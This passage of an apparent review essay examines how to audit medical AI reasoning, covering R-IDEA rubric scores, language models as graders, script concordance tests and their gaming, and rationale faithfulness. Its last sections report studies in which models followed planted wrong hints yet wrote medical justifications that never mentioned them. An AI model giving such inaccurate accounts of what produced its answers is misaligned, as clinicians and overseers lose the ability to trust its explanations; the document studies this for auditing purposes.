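The blood cancer study by Braitsch and colleagues allows a more direct comparison between R-IDEA scores and the content of the reasoning. They also scored the reasoning traces from 17 models on an adapted R-IDEA. The mean score was 8.22, and 91.1% of the traces reached the cut-off of 6. The traces earned 89% of the available points for the differential diagnosis.

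The researchers also compared the models' differentials with lists that specialists had written for each case. The 32 models averaged only 43.6% on this measure, 45 points below the rubric score. Fifteen of them had no full trace to score with the rubric, but the models didn't differ enough from one another for that to explain the gap. Some of the gap may be unfair to the models, since specialists can disagree about what belongs on a list. Much of it probably arises because a rater can give full marks to a clearly ranked list of the wrong diseases.

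Across models, R-IDEA scores had a correlation of 0.56 with overall accuracy, so models with higher-scoring traces tended to be more accurate. The abstract's description of the scores as "decorrelated" from accuracy is therefore too strong. R-IDEA scores account for about 31% of the variation in accuracy between models (0.56 squared). This is useful for comparing models, but a doctor can't tell from it whether a high-scoring rationale is right about her patient.

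### Comparing a rationale with expert reasoning

Newer benchmarks, several of which Jiang and colleagues review, include reference reasoning for each case, so a rationale can lose points for leaving out a decisive step.

MedR-Bench contains 1,453 patient cases, with reference reasoning derived from published case reports. It separately measures whether the steps in a model's reasoning are factually correct (factuality), whether the necessary steps are there (completeness), and how many steps contribute something (efficiency). Models' individual steps were mostly accurate, but critical ones were sometimes missing. The AI's paragraph about the breathless woman would show the same pattern, with high factuality and low completeness. One weakness is that the reference reasoning may be tidier than what anyone thought at the time, because doctors write case reports once they know the diagnosis.

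MedThink-Bench has 500 difficult medical questions, each with step-by-step reasoning written by experts. A language model checks each answer against the experts' steps. Braitsch and colleagues report that its scores correlated at 0.87 with experts' scores. Jiang and colleagues call this promising but not settled, because scores can correlate without agreeing. For example, a grader that scored every rationale 20 points too high would still correlate perfectly with the experts.

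Counting steps also gives trivial and vital steps equal weight. In a study by Ismail and colleagues that the same review covers, clinicians wrote 184 weighted criteria for five difficult scenarios. Models scored 80% to 90% on the simple, low-stakes criteria but met only 32.4% to 41.7% of the criteria essential for safety. On more than half of the essential criteria, every model failed. An unweighted total would have hidden most of this gap between the low-stakes and essential criteria.

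### Can a language model do the grading?

Grading by doctors is slow and expensive, so researchers have tried to automate it. In *Large Language Model–Based Assessment of Clinical Reasoning Documentation*, Schaye, DiTullio and colleagues (2025) trained models to score residents' admission notes at New York University and the University of Cincinnati on parts of R-IDEA. They tested the models on 155 newer notes from New York and 92 from Cincinnati.

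The researchers measured success with the AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen note with a given score above a randomly chosen note without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. The best New York model reached 0.87 for notes with no differential and 0.89 for notes with a fully ranked one. AUROCs for the middle differential score and the two lower explanation scores were only 0.57 to 0.80, which the researchers considered too poor to use.

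They worked around this by reducing the score to a yes-or-no question, whether the note deserved full marks for explaining the leading diagnosis and the alternatives. They had already merged those two explanations into one score because they expected the models to have trouble telling them apart. The AUROC was 0.85 in New York but 0.75 in Cincinnati. The automated score can therefore flag a badly explained note, but it no longer shows whether the missing part is the alternatives, as it was in the AI's first paragraph about the breathless woman. These models were very small by current standards, and newer ones may handle the full scale.

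*Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts* (Stadler, Bucichowski and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models at the Charité hospital in Berlin. Four models each graded 122 short case summaries by medical students five times. The rubric differed from R-IDEA but assessed similar things to its interpretive summary, such as whether the student had turned raw findings into medical concepts. The table gives the results under the most helpful instructions, which included three graded examples with the reasons for their scores. Repeatability is a kappa between a model's five runs.

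| Model | Repeatability | Scores that exactly matched the experts' |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.80 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.99 | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 0.92 | 67% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.52 | 60% |

Without examples, Claude was the most repeatable model, with a perfect kappa of 1.00, but it matched the experts on only 59% of scores, and another model came closer to them. If a hospital runs its automated grader twice and gets the same answer, the grader is consistent but may be making the same mistake each time.

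Agreement was generally higher on yes-or-no items than on items with three levels. Without examples, GPT-4o agreed well with the experts on how students had referred to the patient (0.90 on a chance-corrected measure), but poorly on whether the students had turned findings into concepts (0.24). With examples and reasons, the second figure rose to 0.65. Models therefore seem least reliable at grading the items that need the most medical judgement.

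Jiang and colleagues describe research outside medicine in which replacing rating scales with yes-or-no checklists raised agreement between graders by 0.45 on average. That figure isn't corrected for chance agreement, and the correction can be large. In an audit of 21 models used as graders, raw agreement exceeded kappa, which corrects for chance, by 33 to 41 percentage points.

A model used as a grader may also favour text from models in its own family. In the blood cancer study, Claude Opus 4.6 did the R-IDEA scoring, and Claude models took two of the top three places. The ranking may be fair, because Claude Opus 4.6 also had the highest overall accuracy, which an OpenAI model graded. But an auditor can avoid this possible bias by using a grader from a different company and having clinicians score a sample without seeing the grader's marks.

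### A rubric written for AI

Jiang and colleagues proposed their own rubric in September 2026. It has seven domains: factual accuracy and groundedness, the reasoning process, diagnostic reasoning, reasoning about time, uncertainty, clinical safety, and communication. Raters score each domain from 1 to 5 using written descriptions of each level. They score only expressed clinical reasoning, so a score applies to one response to one case and prompt and does not measure the model's general competence.

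Under this rubric, the AI's original paragraph about the breathless woman would score well for factual accuracy, but it would probably get 1 out of 5 for completeness in the reasoning process domain. That is the score for omitting several critical components, such as a decisive finding or a diagnosis that a doctor must not miss, and the paragraph omits both. If the AI had invented the crackles in her lungs, its score for factual accuracy would fall to 2. A rater using R-IDEA without the chart would have counted the crackles as one more objective finding in favour of heart failure.

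The rubric also has a separate flag for safety-critical errors. R-IDEA has no such flag, so a rationale with no differential can still reach the cut-off with the help of four points for a good summary.

To get these advantages, somebody has to write criteria for each case and decide which findings and diagnoses are critical. That is feasible for a fixed set of test cases, but for thousands of real patients, a clinician would have to work through each chart. If she already knew the outcome, hindsight bias could influence what she called critical.

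Nobody has tested whether raters using this rubric agree, whether it measures what it is meant to, or whether it is useful in practice. The five-point scales may be hard to score automatically, since the New York models did worst on the middle grades. In their review, Jiang and colleagues plan to convert the descriptions into yes-or-no items for automated scoring, but they haven't built that version.

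### The same score from a trainee and from a model

Schaye and colleagues designed R-IDEA so that teachers could give feedback to trainees, who often don't write down their reasoning. Language models rarely omit theirs. The table compares the share of available points that the New York trainees and the models in the blood cancer study earned on each part of the rubric.

| Part | Trainees' notes | Models' reasoning traces |
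|---|---|---|
| Interpretive summary | 84% | 77% |
| Differential diagnosis | 50% | 89% |
| Explanation of the leading diagnosis | 44% | 91% |
| Explanation of alternatives | 25% | 78% |

The cases, graders and kinds of text all differed, so the table can't show who reasons better. It does show that the trainees lost most of their points after the summary, where a busy writer would stop. A trainee who explains an alternative has spent time she could have saved, which is some evidence that she took it seriously. A model can add such an explanation in almost no extra time. A hospital could probably raise its system's score by instructing it to name two alternatives and give two findings for each, whether or not the diagnoses improved.

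A low score can also mislead. Suppose the breathless woman's doctor writes only "Breathless, probably heart failure. CT to exclude embolism." The note scores 3, with one point for the complaint and two for a ranked differential. It would frustrate the colleague who takes over, but the woman would get her scan, which she would not get from the AI's 10-point rationale about heart failure and pneumonia.

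Hirosawa, Harada and colleagues note in *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* (2026) that rubrics such as R-IDEA don't directly measure how well a diagnosis fits the case. They tried to measure this fit automatically by calculating how predictable each suggested diagnosis was to a small language model given the case description. Correct diagnoses were usually more predictable than incorrect ones, but the AUROC was only 0.67, so the method can't yet replace a clinician who knows the medicine.

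The separate scores for each part of R-IDEA are more useful than the total. A zero for alternatives means that the rationale explains none, and a rater can establish that without knowing the outcome or opening the chart. Readers can identify the exact fault in the AI's original paragraph from its zeros for the differential and the alternatives, but not from its total of 6. A rater who has the chart can also catch unsupported claims, such as the crackles. A rater can catch the missing knee operation only if the rater or whoever wrote the criteria knows that it matters.

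## Does AI revise a diagnosis as experts do when a new finding arrives?

Medical schools can test a trainee's reasoning with a script concordance test (SCT), which requires no written explanation, so good writing can't raise the score. The trainee learns one new fact about a patient and says how much it changes the likelihood of a diagnosis. Examiners then compare the answer with those of a panel of experienced doctors. OpenAI's o1-preview got nearly full marks on the R-IDEA rubric but did much worse on the SCT, although models may lose some marks on the SCT because of how they use the answer scale.

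### Illness scripts

The test is named after a theory of how doctors store their knowledge. An illness script is one doctor's organised knowledge of one disease. *Using script theory to cultivate illness script formation and clinical reasoning* describes it as linking the conditions that make the disease more likely, what goes wrong in the body, and the resulting symptoms and signs. A script for pulmonary embolism might link recent leg surgery, a clot blocking an artery in the lung, and sudden breathlessness with a fast pulse. A few cues can bring a whole script to mind, as when a young woman holding one side of her head says the pain started slowly and her doctor thinks of migraine.

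Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008), in *Script Concordance Tests*, explain that doctors keep several hypotheses in mind and judge how each new piece of information affects them. The doctor knows that the breathless woman has heart failure, and swelling in both ankles fits the script for heart failure much better than a calf that is larger on one side. Doctors' scripts differ because they develop from the patients each doctor has seen, so two careful experts can weigh the same finding differently.

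Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues (2018) acknowledge in *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores* that there is little direct evidence that the test measures scripts. In one experiment they cite, people responded faster to findings that were typical of a disease or incompatible with it than to findings that were merely unusual, as script theory predicts. But an auditor doesn't need the theory to be true, because it is sensible to ask any system that offers diagnoses whether a swollen calf should raise the likelihood of a clot, however the system represents its knowledge.

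### An item for the breathless woman

Each case has a short scenario followed by a three-part question. In one case, a 72-year-old woman with known heart failure has been breathless since the morning, three weeks after a left knee replacement.

| If you were thinking of | and then you found | the diagnosis would become |
|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary embolism | Her left calf is more swollen than her right | −2, −1, 0, +1 or +2 |

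On a common version of the scale, −2 means much less likely, −1 less likely, 0 neither more nor less likely, +1 more likely and +2 much more likely. A rater who chooses 0 is judging that the finding makes no difference, not answering "I don't know".

Experienced doctors could reasonably disagree about this item. Swelling in one calf is a classic sign of a clot in a leg vein, which favours +1 or +2. But the new knee is in the same leg, and legs often stay swollen for weeks after a knee replacement, so a doctor who sees many such patients might answer 0.

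Fournier and colleagues want some disagreement among the experts, though in most exams that would be the sign of a bad question. Questions that divide the panel a little are better at separating experienced examinees from inexperienced ones. They advise against using questions with very wide disagreement, which is just noise. They recommend a panel of 10 to 20 doctors, each of whom takes the test alone, and about three questions per case.

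### Why an expert doesn't score 100%

An answer's credit is the number of panellists who chose it divided by the number who chose the most common answer. Suppose 15 doctors answer the question about the calf.

| Answer | Panellists | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 2/9 = 0.22 |
| +1 | 9 | 9/9 = 1 |
| +2 | 4 | 4/9 = 0.44 |

The examinee's final score is the average credit over all questions, as a percentage.

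The panellists wouldn't all get full marks. Nine earn 1, four earn 0.44 and two earn 0.22, for an average of (9 × 1 + 4 × 0.44 + 2 × 0.22) / 15, or about 0.75. This is slightly too high, because each panellist's own answer helped to set the credits. Scoring each panellist against the other 14 lowers the average to 0.70. An examinee must give the majority answer every time to score 100%, which few individual experts would do.

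A raw score of 68% is therefore hard to interpret without the panel's own score. In *Construct validity of script concordance testing*, 13 general practitioners averaged 70.4% and 105 students averaged 64.9%, a difference of only 5.5 points. A reader used to ordinary exam marks would probably think both groups had done badly.

### Language models take the test

Liam McCoy and colleagues gave the test to ten language models in a 2025 *NEJM AI* study. The 750 questions came from ten sets of exams across several countries and specialties. Nine of the sets had never been released, so their answers are unlikely to have been in the models' training data. The researchers compared the models' results with those of 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* reports these scores.

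| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| o3 | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o | 63.9% |
| o1-preview | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 55.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 52.1% |

The models built for step-by-step reasoning matched or beat students on several of the exams but didn't reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians. The scores seem repeatable, because an earlier version of the study, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, reported 63.6% for GPT-4o and 58.5% for o1-preview, almost the same as in the final version.

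The models chose −2 and +2 too often, and they often failed to recognise that a finding should change nothing. ICT&Health's *Study* (2025) reports McCoy's explanation that models try to justify irrelevant facts that an experienced clinician would ignore. Suppose the new finding is that the breathless woman had her gallbladder removed 20 years ago. An operation that long ago has no bearing on a clot today, so the right answer is 0. A model that answers +1 has probably connected "surgery" with "clot", and it could easily write a persuasive sentence about surgery as a risk factor.

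PcMED Project suggests that training a model to explain its thinking step by step may make it less flexible under uncertainty. The scores only partly support this. o1-preview and DeepSeek R1, which had this training, scored below GPT-4o, which did not have it, but o3 also had it and scored highest. The models also differ in many other ways, so the table can't isolate the effect of this training.

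These models are all several generations old, and nobody appears to have published scores on the 750 questions for newer ones. The study is good evidence that a model can do well on rubrics and badly on this test, but it is a poor guide to how a current model would do.

### Items from real emergency patients

*ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025), a later set of questions, tests somewhat newer models in a different format. Its 194 cases are based on the notes of patients at a large academic emergency department. An emergency physician wrote each case with three to five possible diagnoses. Each case proceeds in steps. At each one, the model receives a new piece of evidence, such as a laboratory result or scan, rates its effect from −2 to +2, and ranks the diagnoses again. Two attending physicians answered the same questions independently, and a third settled disagreements. The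 researchers collected 2,555 physician annotations, covering 787 questions and the final ranking in each case.

The two physicians chose exactly the same answer only 52.6% of the time. This matters for the scoring, because a standard SCT would have preserved their disagreement as partial credit, whereas here the models had to match a single agreed answer. To soften this, Mehandru and colleagues used a weighted kappa:

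κ_w = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ, where wᵢⱼ = |i − j| / 4

Oᵢⱼ is the number of times the physicians' answer was *i* and the model's was *j*, and Eᵢⱼ is the number expected by chance. The weight *w* makes the penalty grow with the distance between the two answers. If the physicians' answer is +1, a model answer of +2 gets a third of the penalty that −2 would.

| Model | Agreement with physicians (κ_w) | With the physician's reason supplied | Non-zero answers |
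|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.677 | 0.795 | 354 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.676 | 0.796 | 323 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.662 | 0.771 | 418 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 Thinking | 0.652 | 0.756 | 737 |

Step-by-step reasoning before the answer didn't help. The two versions of GPT-5.2 performed almost identically, and Claude ranked the diagnoses slightly but significantly worse with extended thinking than without.

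The last column suggests that the models differ in style rather than all being overconfident in the same way. Claude with extended thinking was more than twice as likely as GPT-5.2 Thinking to rate a finding as one that mattered, yet the two agreed with the physicians to a similar degree. An auditor would need to know which way a particular system leans, because rating too many findings as important produces false alarms, while rating too few misses clues.

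Mehandru and colleagues take the improvement in the third column as a sign that the models have the medical knowledge but struggle to structure and update their beliefs. I don't think the column can show this

The reasons given to the model sometimes reveal the answer. One was that embolism "is not classically associated with abdominal tenderness", which made it the least likely diagnosis. A model that reads this hardly needs to work out for itself how the finding changes the diagnosis. The researchers partly concede this, noting that the reasons may help by directing the model to the most relevant diagnosis.

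They also found that accuracy fell in the later steps of a case, and they suggest that early mistakes carry over. Their other results don't fit that explanation well. Seven of the eight models named the right diagnosis more often when the evidence came in steps than when it came all at once (69.6% against 61.3% for GPT-5.2). The prompts differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that steps help. But accuracy may have fallen in the later steps because the cases with the most steps were the hardest.

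Unfolding cases are realistic, but Fournier and colleagues advise against them in an SCT because one answer can affect the next. A model that misreads the first finding may lose marks on the next three questions for the same reason, so 787 linked questions provide less information than 787 separate ones.

### Scoring well without knowing any medicine

In *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test scores*, Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage (2013) rescored an existing exam and exposed a serious weakness in the scoring rule. An examinee who answered 0 to every question would have outscored most of the people who took the exam properly. Examinees could also have raised their scores a great deal by never choosing −2 or +2.

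That exam had a panel of only eight, so Lubarsky and colleagues repeated the exercise on three exams with at least 15 panellists each.

| Exam | Average examinee | Always answering 0 | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation oncology | 59.3% | 52.2% | 35.8% |
| Neurology | 67.9% | 53.2% | 35.9% |
| General surgery | 68.1% | 51.7% | 42.6% |

With the larger panels, answering 0 to every question no longer beat the average examinee. It still earned more than half the marks, and in radiation oncology it slightly beat the average medical student (51.6%). Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview's 52.1% in the study by McCoy and colleagues is about what this strategy earned, though the comparison is rough because the questions were different. Anyone who publishes a model's score should also publish what "always 0" would get on the same questions.

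The strategy works because panellists seldom choose the ends of the scale. In Peyrony, Hutin and colleagues (2020), *Impact of panelists' experience on script concordance test scores of medical students*, 75 doctors gave 2,250 answers, of which only 17% were −2 or +2 and 30% were 0. An examinee who avoids the extremes will therefore get partial credit on many questions where one who chooses them gets none.

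Test writers can defeat the strategy of always answering 0 by removing most of the questions whose most common answer is 0. In the radiation oncology exam, the strategy clearly failed once such questions made up less than 7% of the total. But an AI audit would do better to keep these questions and report their results separately, because they test whether a model can ignore an irrelevant finding.

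Lineberry and colleagues also object that the scoring key can be illogical. Suppose seven panellists answer +1 (the finding makes the diagnosis more likely), six answer −1 (less likely) and two answer 0 (no difference). An examinee who answers −1 then scores 0.86, while one who answers 0 scores only 0.29, even though 0 is closer to the panel's most common answer. Careful test writers discard questions that split the panel like this, but questions with milder splits can remain.

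A different panel would also produce a different score. When Peyrony and colleagues replaced a panel of 20 residents with 20 experienced physicians, the median student score fell only slightly, from 69.1% to 65.4%, but individual changes typically ranged from an 11.5-point fall to a 4-point rise. Their exam had only 30 questions, and a longer one would average out much of this movement. A hospital comparing two AI systems on a short test should be wary of a difference of a few points.

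### Do right answers come from right reasoning?

An examinee can choose +1 for a bad reason and still get full credit. Wan, Tor and Hudson (2020), in *Examining response process validity of script concordance testing*, checked how often this happens by asking 209 medical students to write down their reasoning before they chose an answer. In one of their example questions, which is similar to the breathless woman's case, a man has chest pain and breathlessness, and the new finding is swelling in one leg.

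Only ten of the 2,379 answers that earned full or partial credit rested on faulty reasoning. If that figure is right, it strongly supports the test, but it is suspiciously low. One researcher did all the coding, and the categories depended on whether the answer had earned credit, which could easily have made him more forgiving of the reasoning behind credited answers. The grounds for doubting doctors' explanations also apply to the students, who may have inferred the reasons they gave.

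Partial credit has another problem. Of 700 answers that earned it, Wan and colleagues judged 696 to have reasoning that agreed with the experts', even though these students had chosen a different answer from most of the experts. This is possible because a written explanation can justify the direction of a change fairly well but can hardly justify its size. For example, "one-sided swelling suggests a clot" explains why the likelihood should rise, but not whether it should rise by one step or two.

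The explanations helped identify bad questions. In one scenario, a man had had stomach pain for three days, and the new finding was that antacids relieved it. The panel thought this made an endoscopy much less appropriate. Many students thought it made one more appropriate because they assumed the pain kept coming back, and they got no credit. Their reasoning was sound given that assumption, so the researchers rewrote the scenario to say that he had never had the pain before. A language model can misread a vague question in the same way, and an auditor who saw only its score would blame the lost marks on poor judgement.

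None of this shows how often a language model gets the right answer for a wrong reason. Students who know enough to pick +1 may usually know why, but a model's answer may not be connected to its explanation in that way.

### How much is answering style?

If a model answers +2 to the question about the calf, it is right that the finding favours a clot, but it gets 0.44 instead of 1. If it did the same on a hundred similar questions, it would score 44%, despite being right about the direction every time. That is less than a model would score by answering 0 to everything on the exams above.

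The scale's wording also varies between tests, which makes this worse. In the questions used by Wan and colleagues, +2 means "much more likely", which describes a change. In an example from Lubarsky and colleagues, it means "certain or almost certain", which describes the resulting likelihood. A doctor might think that the breathless woman has a 20% chance of an embolism, and that one swollen calf is three times as common in patients with an embolism as in patients without one. The odds then rise from 0.25 to 0.75, and the probability from 20% to 43%. The probability has more than doubled, so +2 is defensible under the first wording, but 43% is far from "almost certain", so the same belief could justify +1 under the second.

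Scoring the answers again on a three-point scale (less likely, no change or more likely) is a simple way to separate style from judgement. Lineberry and colleagues recommend a three-point scale, according to *Assessment methods in medical specialist assessments in the DACH region*. In the example with 15 panellists, 13 would then have said "more likely", and a model that answered +2 would score 1 instead of 0.44. The difference is the credit it lost by overshooting. If 13 panellists had said 0 to the gallbladder question and two had said +1, a model that answered +1 would get 0.15 on either scale. The low score is appropriate because the model has treated an irrelevant fact as evidence.

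Guessing earns more on a three-point scale, so the new scores need new baselines. In the exams that Lubarsky and colleagues studied, random answers earned between 43.7% and 53.8% on this scale.

McCoy and colleagues' overall percentages mix the two kinds of error, so they don't show how much of the deficit is style. Style is unlikely to explain all of it, because failing to recognise an uninformative finding is an error of judgement on any scale. The emergency cases also provide a measure of how well two final rankings of the diagnoses agree. This measure doesn't involve the scale, so a model can't lose marks by overusing +2. The correlation was 0.766 between the two physicians, and at best 0.634 between a model and the physicians' agreed ranking.

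Revising a diagnosis too far can also cause harm. If an AI tells the breathless woman's doctor that a clot is now almost certain, when the new finding only makes it more likely, the doctor may start her on an anti-clotting drug without waiting for the scan.

### When the panel may be wrong

The test rewards agreement with doctors, but a good system should sometimes disagree with them. In the Boston emergency experiment, o1 listed the right diagnosis more often than either attending physician did. If a system like that rates a finding differently from the panel, the panel may have misjudged it, in which case the system would lose marks for a correct rating.

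Custers (2018), in *The script concordance test*, thinks the scoring effectively treats a majority opinion as the truth. Panellists don't have to defend their answers, so an examinee who sides with a minority never learns what, if anything, was wrong with that view. He considers the test unsuitable for pass-or-fail exams but thinks it could be used in teaching.

He also points out that 0 is hard to defend on grounds of probability. Suppose the new finding is that the breathless woman stopped taking her diuretic last week. Many doctors would answer 0 for embolism because the finding has no direct bearing on clots. But it makes worsening heart failure more likely, and since that would explain her breathlessness, there is less reason to suspect a clot. A careful reasoner could therefore answer −1. This might explain some of the models' apparent failures to recognise uninformative findings, although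 it wouldn't explain the gallbladder example.

Researchers could instead judge the answers against patient data. They could count how often one calf is swollen in breathless patients with and without a clot, and calculate how far the finding should move the estimate. Where the data exist, this would be a better standard than a panel. For many combinations, such as a swollen calf three weeks after surgery on the same leg in someone with heart failure, there may be too few patients to count. One patient's outcome can't show how far the estimate should have moved, because she may have a clot even if the finding was uninformative.

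Agreement with a panel seems to reflect something that doctors learn. Residents averaged 71.2% on the radiation oncology exam and students 51.6%. This comparison is partly circular because experienced doctors set the answer key, and it can't show that their shared view is correct. Still, the panel's answers deserve more weight when its members nearly all agree. If 14 of 15 doctors rate a finding as irrelevant and the AI rates it as nearly proving the diagnosis, somebody should investigate before the system is used with patients. If the panel splits between +1 and +2, it hardly matters which one the AI picks. An audit could therefore report the near-unanimous questions separately.

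### Language models as panellists

A panel of 15 doctors costs more than 15 calls to a language model, so some teachers have tried simulated panels. In *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners*, GPT-4o wrote a 32-question test in heart and lung medicine for 25 second-year students. Six language models, three of them trained on the course material, supplied the scoring key and the feedback.

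That may be good enough for practice questions, but it is a poor way to audit an AI. If models tend to overrate irrelevant findings, an answer key written by a panel of models will contain that error, and the AI being audited will get credit for making the same error.

Simulated panels may also agree too much. *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels* put 180 questions from a pathology consensus exercise to older language models, prompting each one five times. The original 24 human experts had reached agreement on 78.3% of them. Every model's answers agreed more often than that at every setting, and Llama 3's agreed on all 180 questions at its least random setting. A panel like this would remove the partial credit the SCT is supposed to give. If all 15 simulated panellists chose +1 for the swollen calf, an examinee who answered +2 would score 0 instead of 0.44, and one who had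 seen a hundred swollen legs after knee surgery and answered 0 would score 0 instead of 0.22.

### Using the test in an audit

An auditor can use the SCT to examine an AI's judgement without relying on its written reasons. The questions should reflect the kinds of patients the hospital sees, and a good share of them should contain a finding that changes nothing. The auditor can also check the model's ratings against its diagnoses by asking for a ranked differential for the breathless woman without the calf measurement, then again with it in a fresh session. If the model rates the finding +1 but leaves embolism in the same place both times, the rating may be a poor guide to its diagnoses, although a small rise in likelihood won't always change a ranking. Mehandru and colleagues found that ratings and rankings pointed the same way 87% to 100% of the time, but their models produced both in the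 same response, which makes it easy to keep them consistent.

The auditor can then ask for a rationale and have a clinician judge it without seeing the answer's score, which avoids the weakness in the coding by Wan and colleagues. Suppose the AI answers +1 and explains that the clot in the woman's lung is stopping blood from draining out of her leg. The answer earns full credit, but the explanation reverses the usual order of events, in which the clot forms in the leg and travels to the lung. Another system might correctly explain that swelling on one side suggests a clot in a leg vein but then answer 0, an error that a reviewer who read only the explanation would miss.

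## Does an AI's rationale report what produced its answer?

An AI's rationale often doesn't report what produced its answer. When researchers added a wrong hint to medical exam questions, three leading models from 2025 usually followed it, and two of them almost never mentioned the hint in their rationales. The evidence about ordinary clinical findings is weaker, because a finding can contribute to a diagnosis without determining it.

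### Changing one detail

An auditor can't look inside a commercial model, but she can change one detail of a case, run both versions many times and compare the answers. If the two versions get different answers more often than repeats of the same version do, the detail influenced the answers. She then reads the rationales to see whether they mention it.

Suppose, as before, that the system diagnosing the breathless woman lists pulmonary embolism twice as often once the auditor deletes "heart failure" from the triage entry. The entry clearly affects the system's answers. To find out whether the rationales are faithful, the auditor has to count how many mention the entry.

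| | Rationale mentions the triage entry as a reason | Rationale doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the entry changes the diagnosis | Faithful about the entry | Unfaithful, because it leaves out an influence |
| Deleting the entry changes nothing | Possibly unfaithful | Faithful about the entry |

This test measures both robustness and faithfulness, which are easy to confuse. A system is robust to the triage entry if its diagnosis stays the same when the entry is removed. If the entry does change the diagnosis, the system can still be faithful, provided its rationale cites the nurse's impression as a factor. The doctor could then discount that impression.

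Barez, Wu and colleagues use a stricter definition in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. They call a reasoning trace faithful only if its reasoning is sound, the answer depends on the reasons given, and the trace includes every relevant cause. Requiring sound reasoning makes the term less useful for an audit, since a trace that accurately reported a bad reason would count as unfaithful. But their warning against treating traces as explanations applies to medicine in particular, because 16 of 42 recent medical AI papers that used reasoning traces treated them as a way to interpret the model.

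### Removing the findings that a model cites

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions from MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions. In their first experiment, each model answered a question in up to five steps and supported each step with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then replaced one quotation at a time with the word REDACTED and asked the question again.

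| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removals that changed the answer | 10% | 12% | 11% |
| Questions first answered correctly | 92 | 86 | 89 |
| Removals that turned a correct answer wrong | 5% | 11% | 9% |
| Questions first answered wrongly | 8 | 14 | 11 |
| Removals that turned a wrong answer right ("rescue") | 31% | 14% | 22% |

The models gave the same answer about nine times in ten when the passage they had cited was removed. Afolabi and colleagues take this as a sign that the models often wrote their reasons to fit an answer they already had.

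That conclusion is too strong, because the remaining text often contained the same information. In their published example, a baby boy has recurrent bacterial infections, pale skin, silver hair and abnormal white blood cells, which together suggest a rare inherited disease. The researchers redacted "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence still said that he had been hospitalized several times for bacterial infections, so even a perfectly faithful model would be expected to give the same answer.

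A system can also use a finding whose removal doesn't change the diagnosis, because the other findings are sufficient. Suppose a system diagnoses heart failure whenever at least two of four findings are present: known heart failure, new breathlessness, swollen ankles and a high BNP. The breathless woman has all four, so removing any one of them changes nothing. A rationale that lists all four is faithful, because the system counts every one. To detect this, an auditor has to remove findings in combination. Each finding determines the diagnosis in three of the eight possible combinations of the other three.

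The rescue rates are even less informative. Afolabi and colleagues say that removing steps improved answers more often than it harmed them, but they reach this by comparing a percentage of 92 questions with a percentage of eight. For ChatGPT-5, 5% of 92 is about 4.6 correct answers lost, and 31% of eight is about 2.5 gained. All three models became less accurate when the researchers removed the passages they had cited, which is what one would expect if those passages mattered. (The article's text puts Claude's loss at one percentage point and its table at eight. The figures above imply about 7.5, so the table is probably right.)

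Some rescues would probably have happened even if nothing had been removed. If a model answers a hard question correctly in 70% of runs and gets it wrong the first time, a second run of the same text still has a 70% chance of being right. The article describes no repeat runs of unaltered questions, so it is also unclear how much of the 10% to 12% is ordinary variation.

### Wrong hints

The hint experiment gives much clearer evidence. Afolabi and colleagues added to each question a line naming one option as the correct answer, and asked for two to four sentences of reasoning.

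| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without a hint | 91% | 89% | 87% |
| Accuracy with a wrong hint | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Chose the wrong hinted option | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Mentioned using the hint | 0% | 51% | 0% |

The wrong hint changed 72% of ChatGPT-5's answers, and none of the rationales mentioned it. Redundant evidence can't explain the omission, because the hint was the only change to the question. Claude acknowledged the hint more often, but it chose the hinted option 80% of the time whether or not it did so. When the hint was correct, Claude's accuracy rose from 89% to 100%, yet none of its 100 rationales acknowledged the hint.

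A program identified acknowledgements by searching for set phrases containing the word "hint", such as "based on the hint". It would have missed a rationale saying that the question had already supplied the answer, so the true rates of acknowledgement may be higher. The researchers did check some of the program's decisions by hand and found no mistakes.

The bigger problem is that an explicit hint is unlike anything in a patient's chart. A line such as "the correct answer is B" presents the answer as settled, and a model trained to follow instructions may treat it as part of the task. The triage nurse's "heart failure" is a colleague's early impression, which a doctor would expect to revise. So a hospital can't conclude that its system would follow the triage entry 74% to 85% of the time. The models' failure to mention the hint is more worrying, because it shows that they can write a medical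 justification for an answer they gave for another reason.

Afolabi and colleagues also tested a subtler cue. They showed each model three worked examples in which the right answer was always option B, then a question with a different right answer. The models wrongly chose B only 1% or 2% of the time. Barez and colleagues describe earlier research in which this cue often misled GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, whose explanations never mentioned it. The newer models' explanations didn't mention it either, but it hadn't influenced their answers.

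In their last experiment, five physicians and ten laypeople rated the models' replies to 30 questions from an online medical forum. The physicians scored ChatGPT-5 clearly above Claude for medical accuracy (4.03 against 3.65 out of 5), while the laypeople trusted the two about equally (3.98 and 3.91). These ratings measure how good the replies seemed, not their faithfulness, because no reader could have known what had influenced them.

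### Seven kinds of hint

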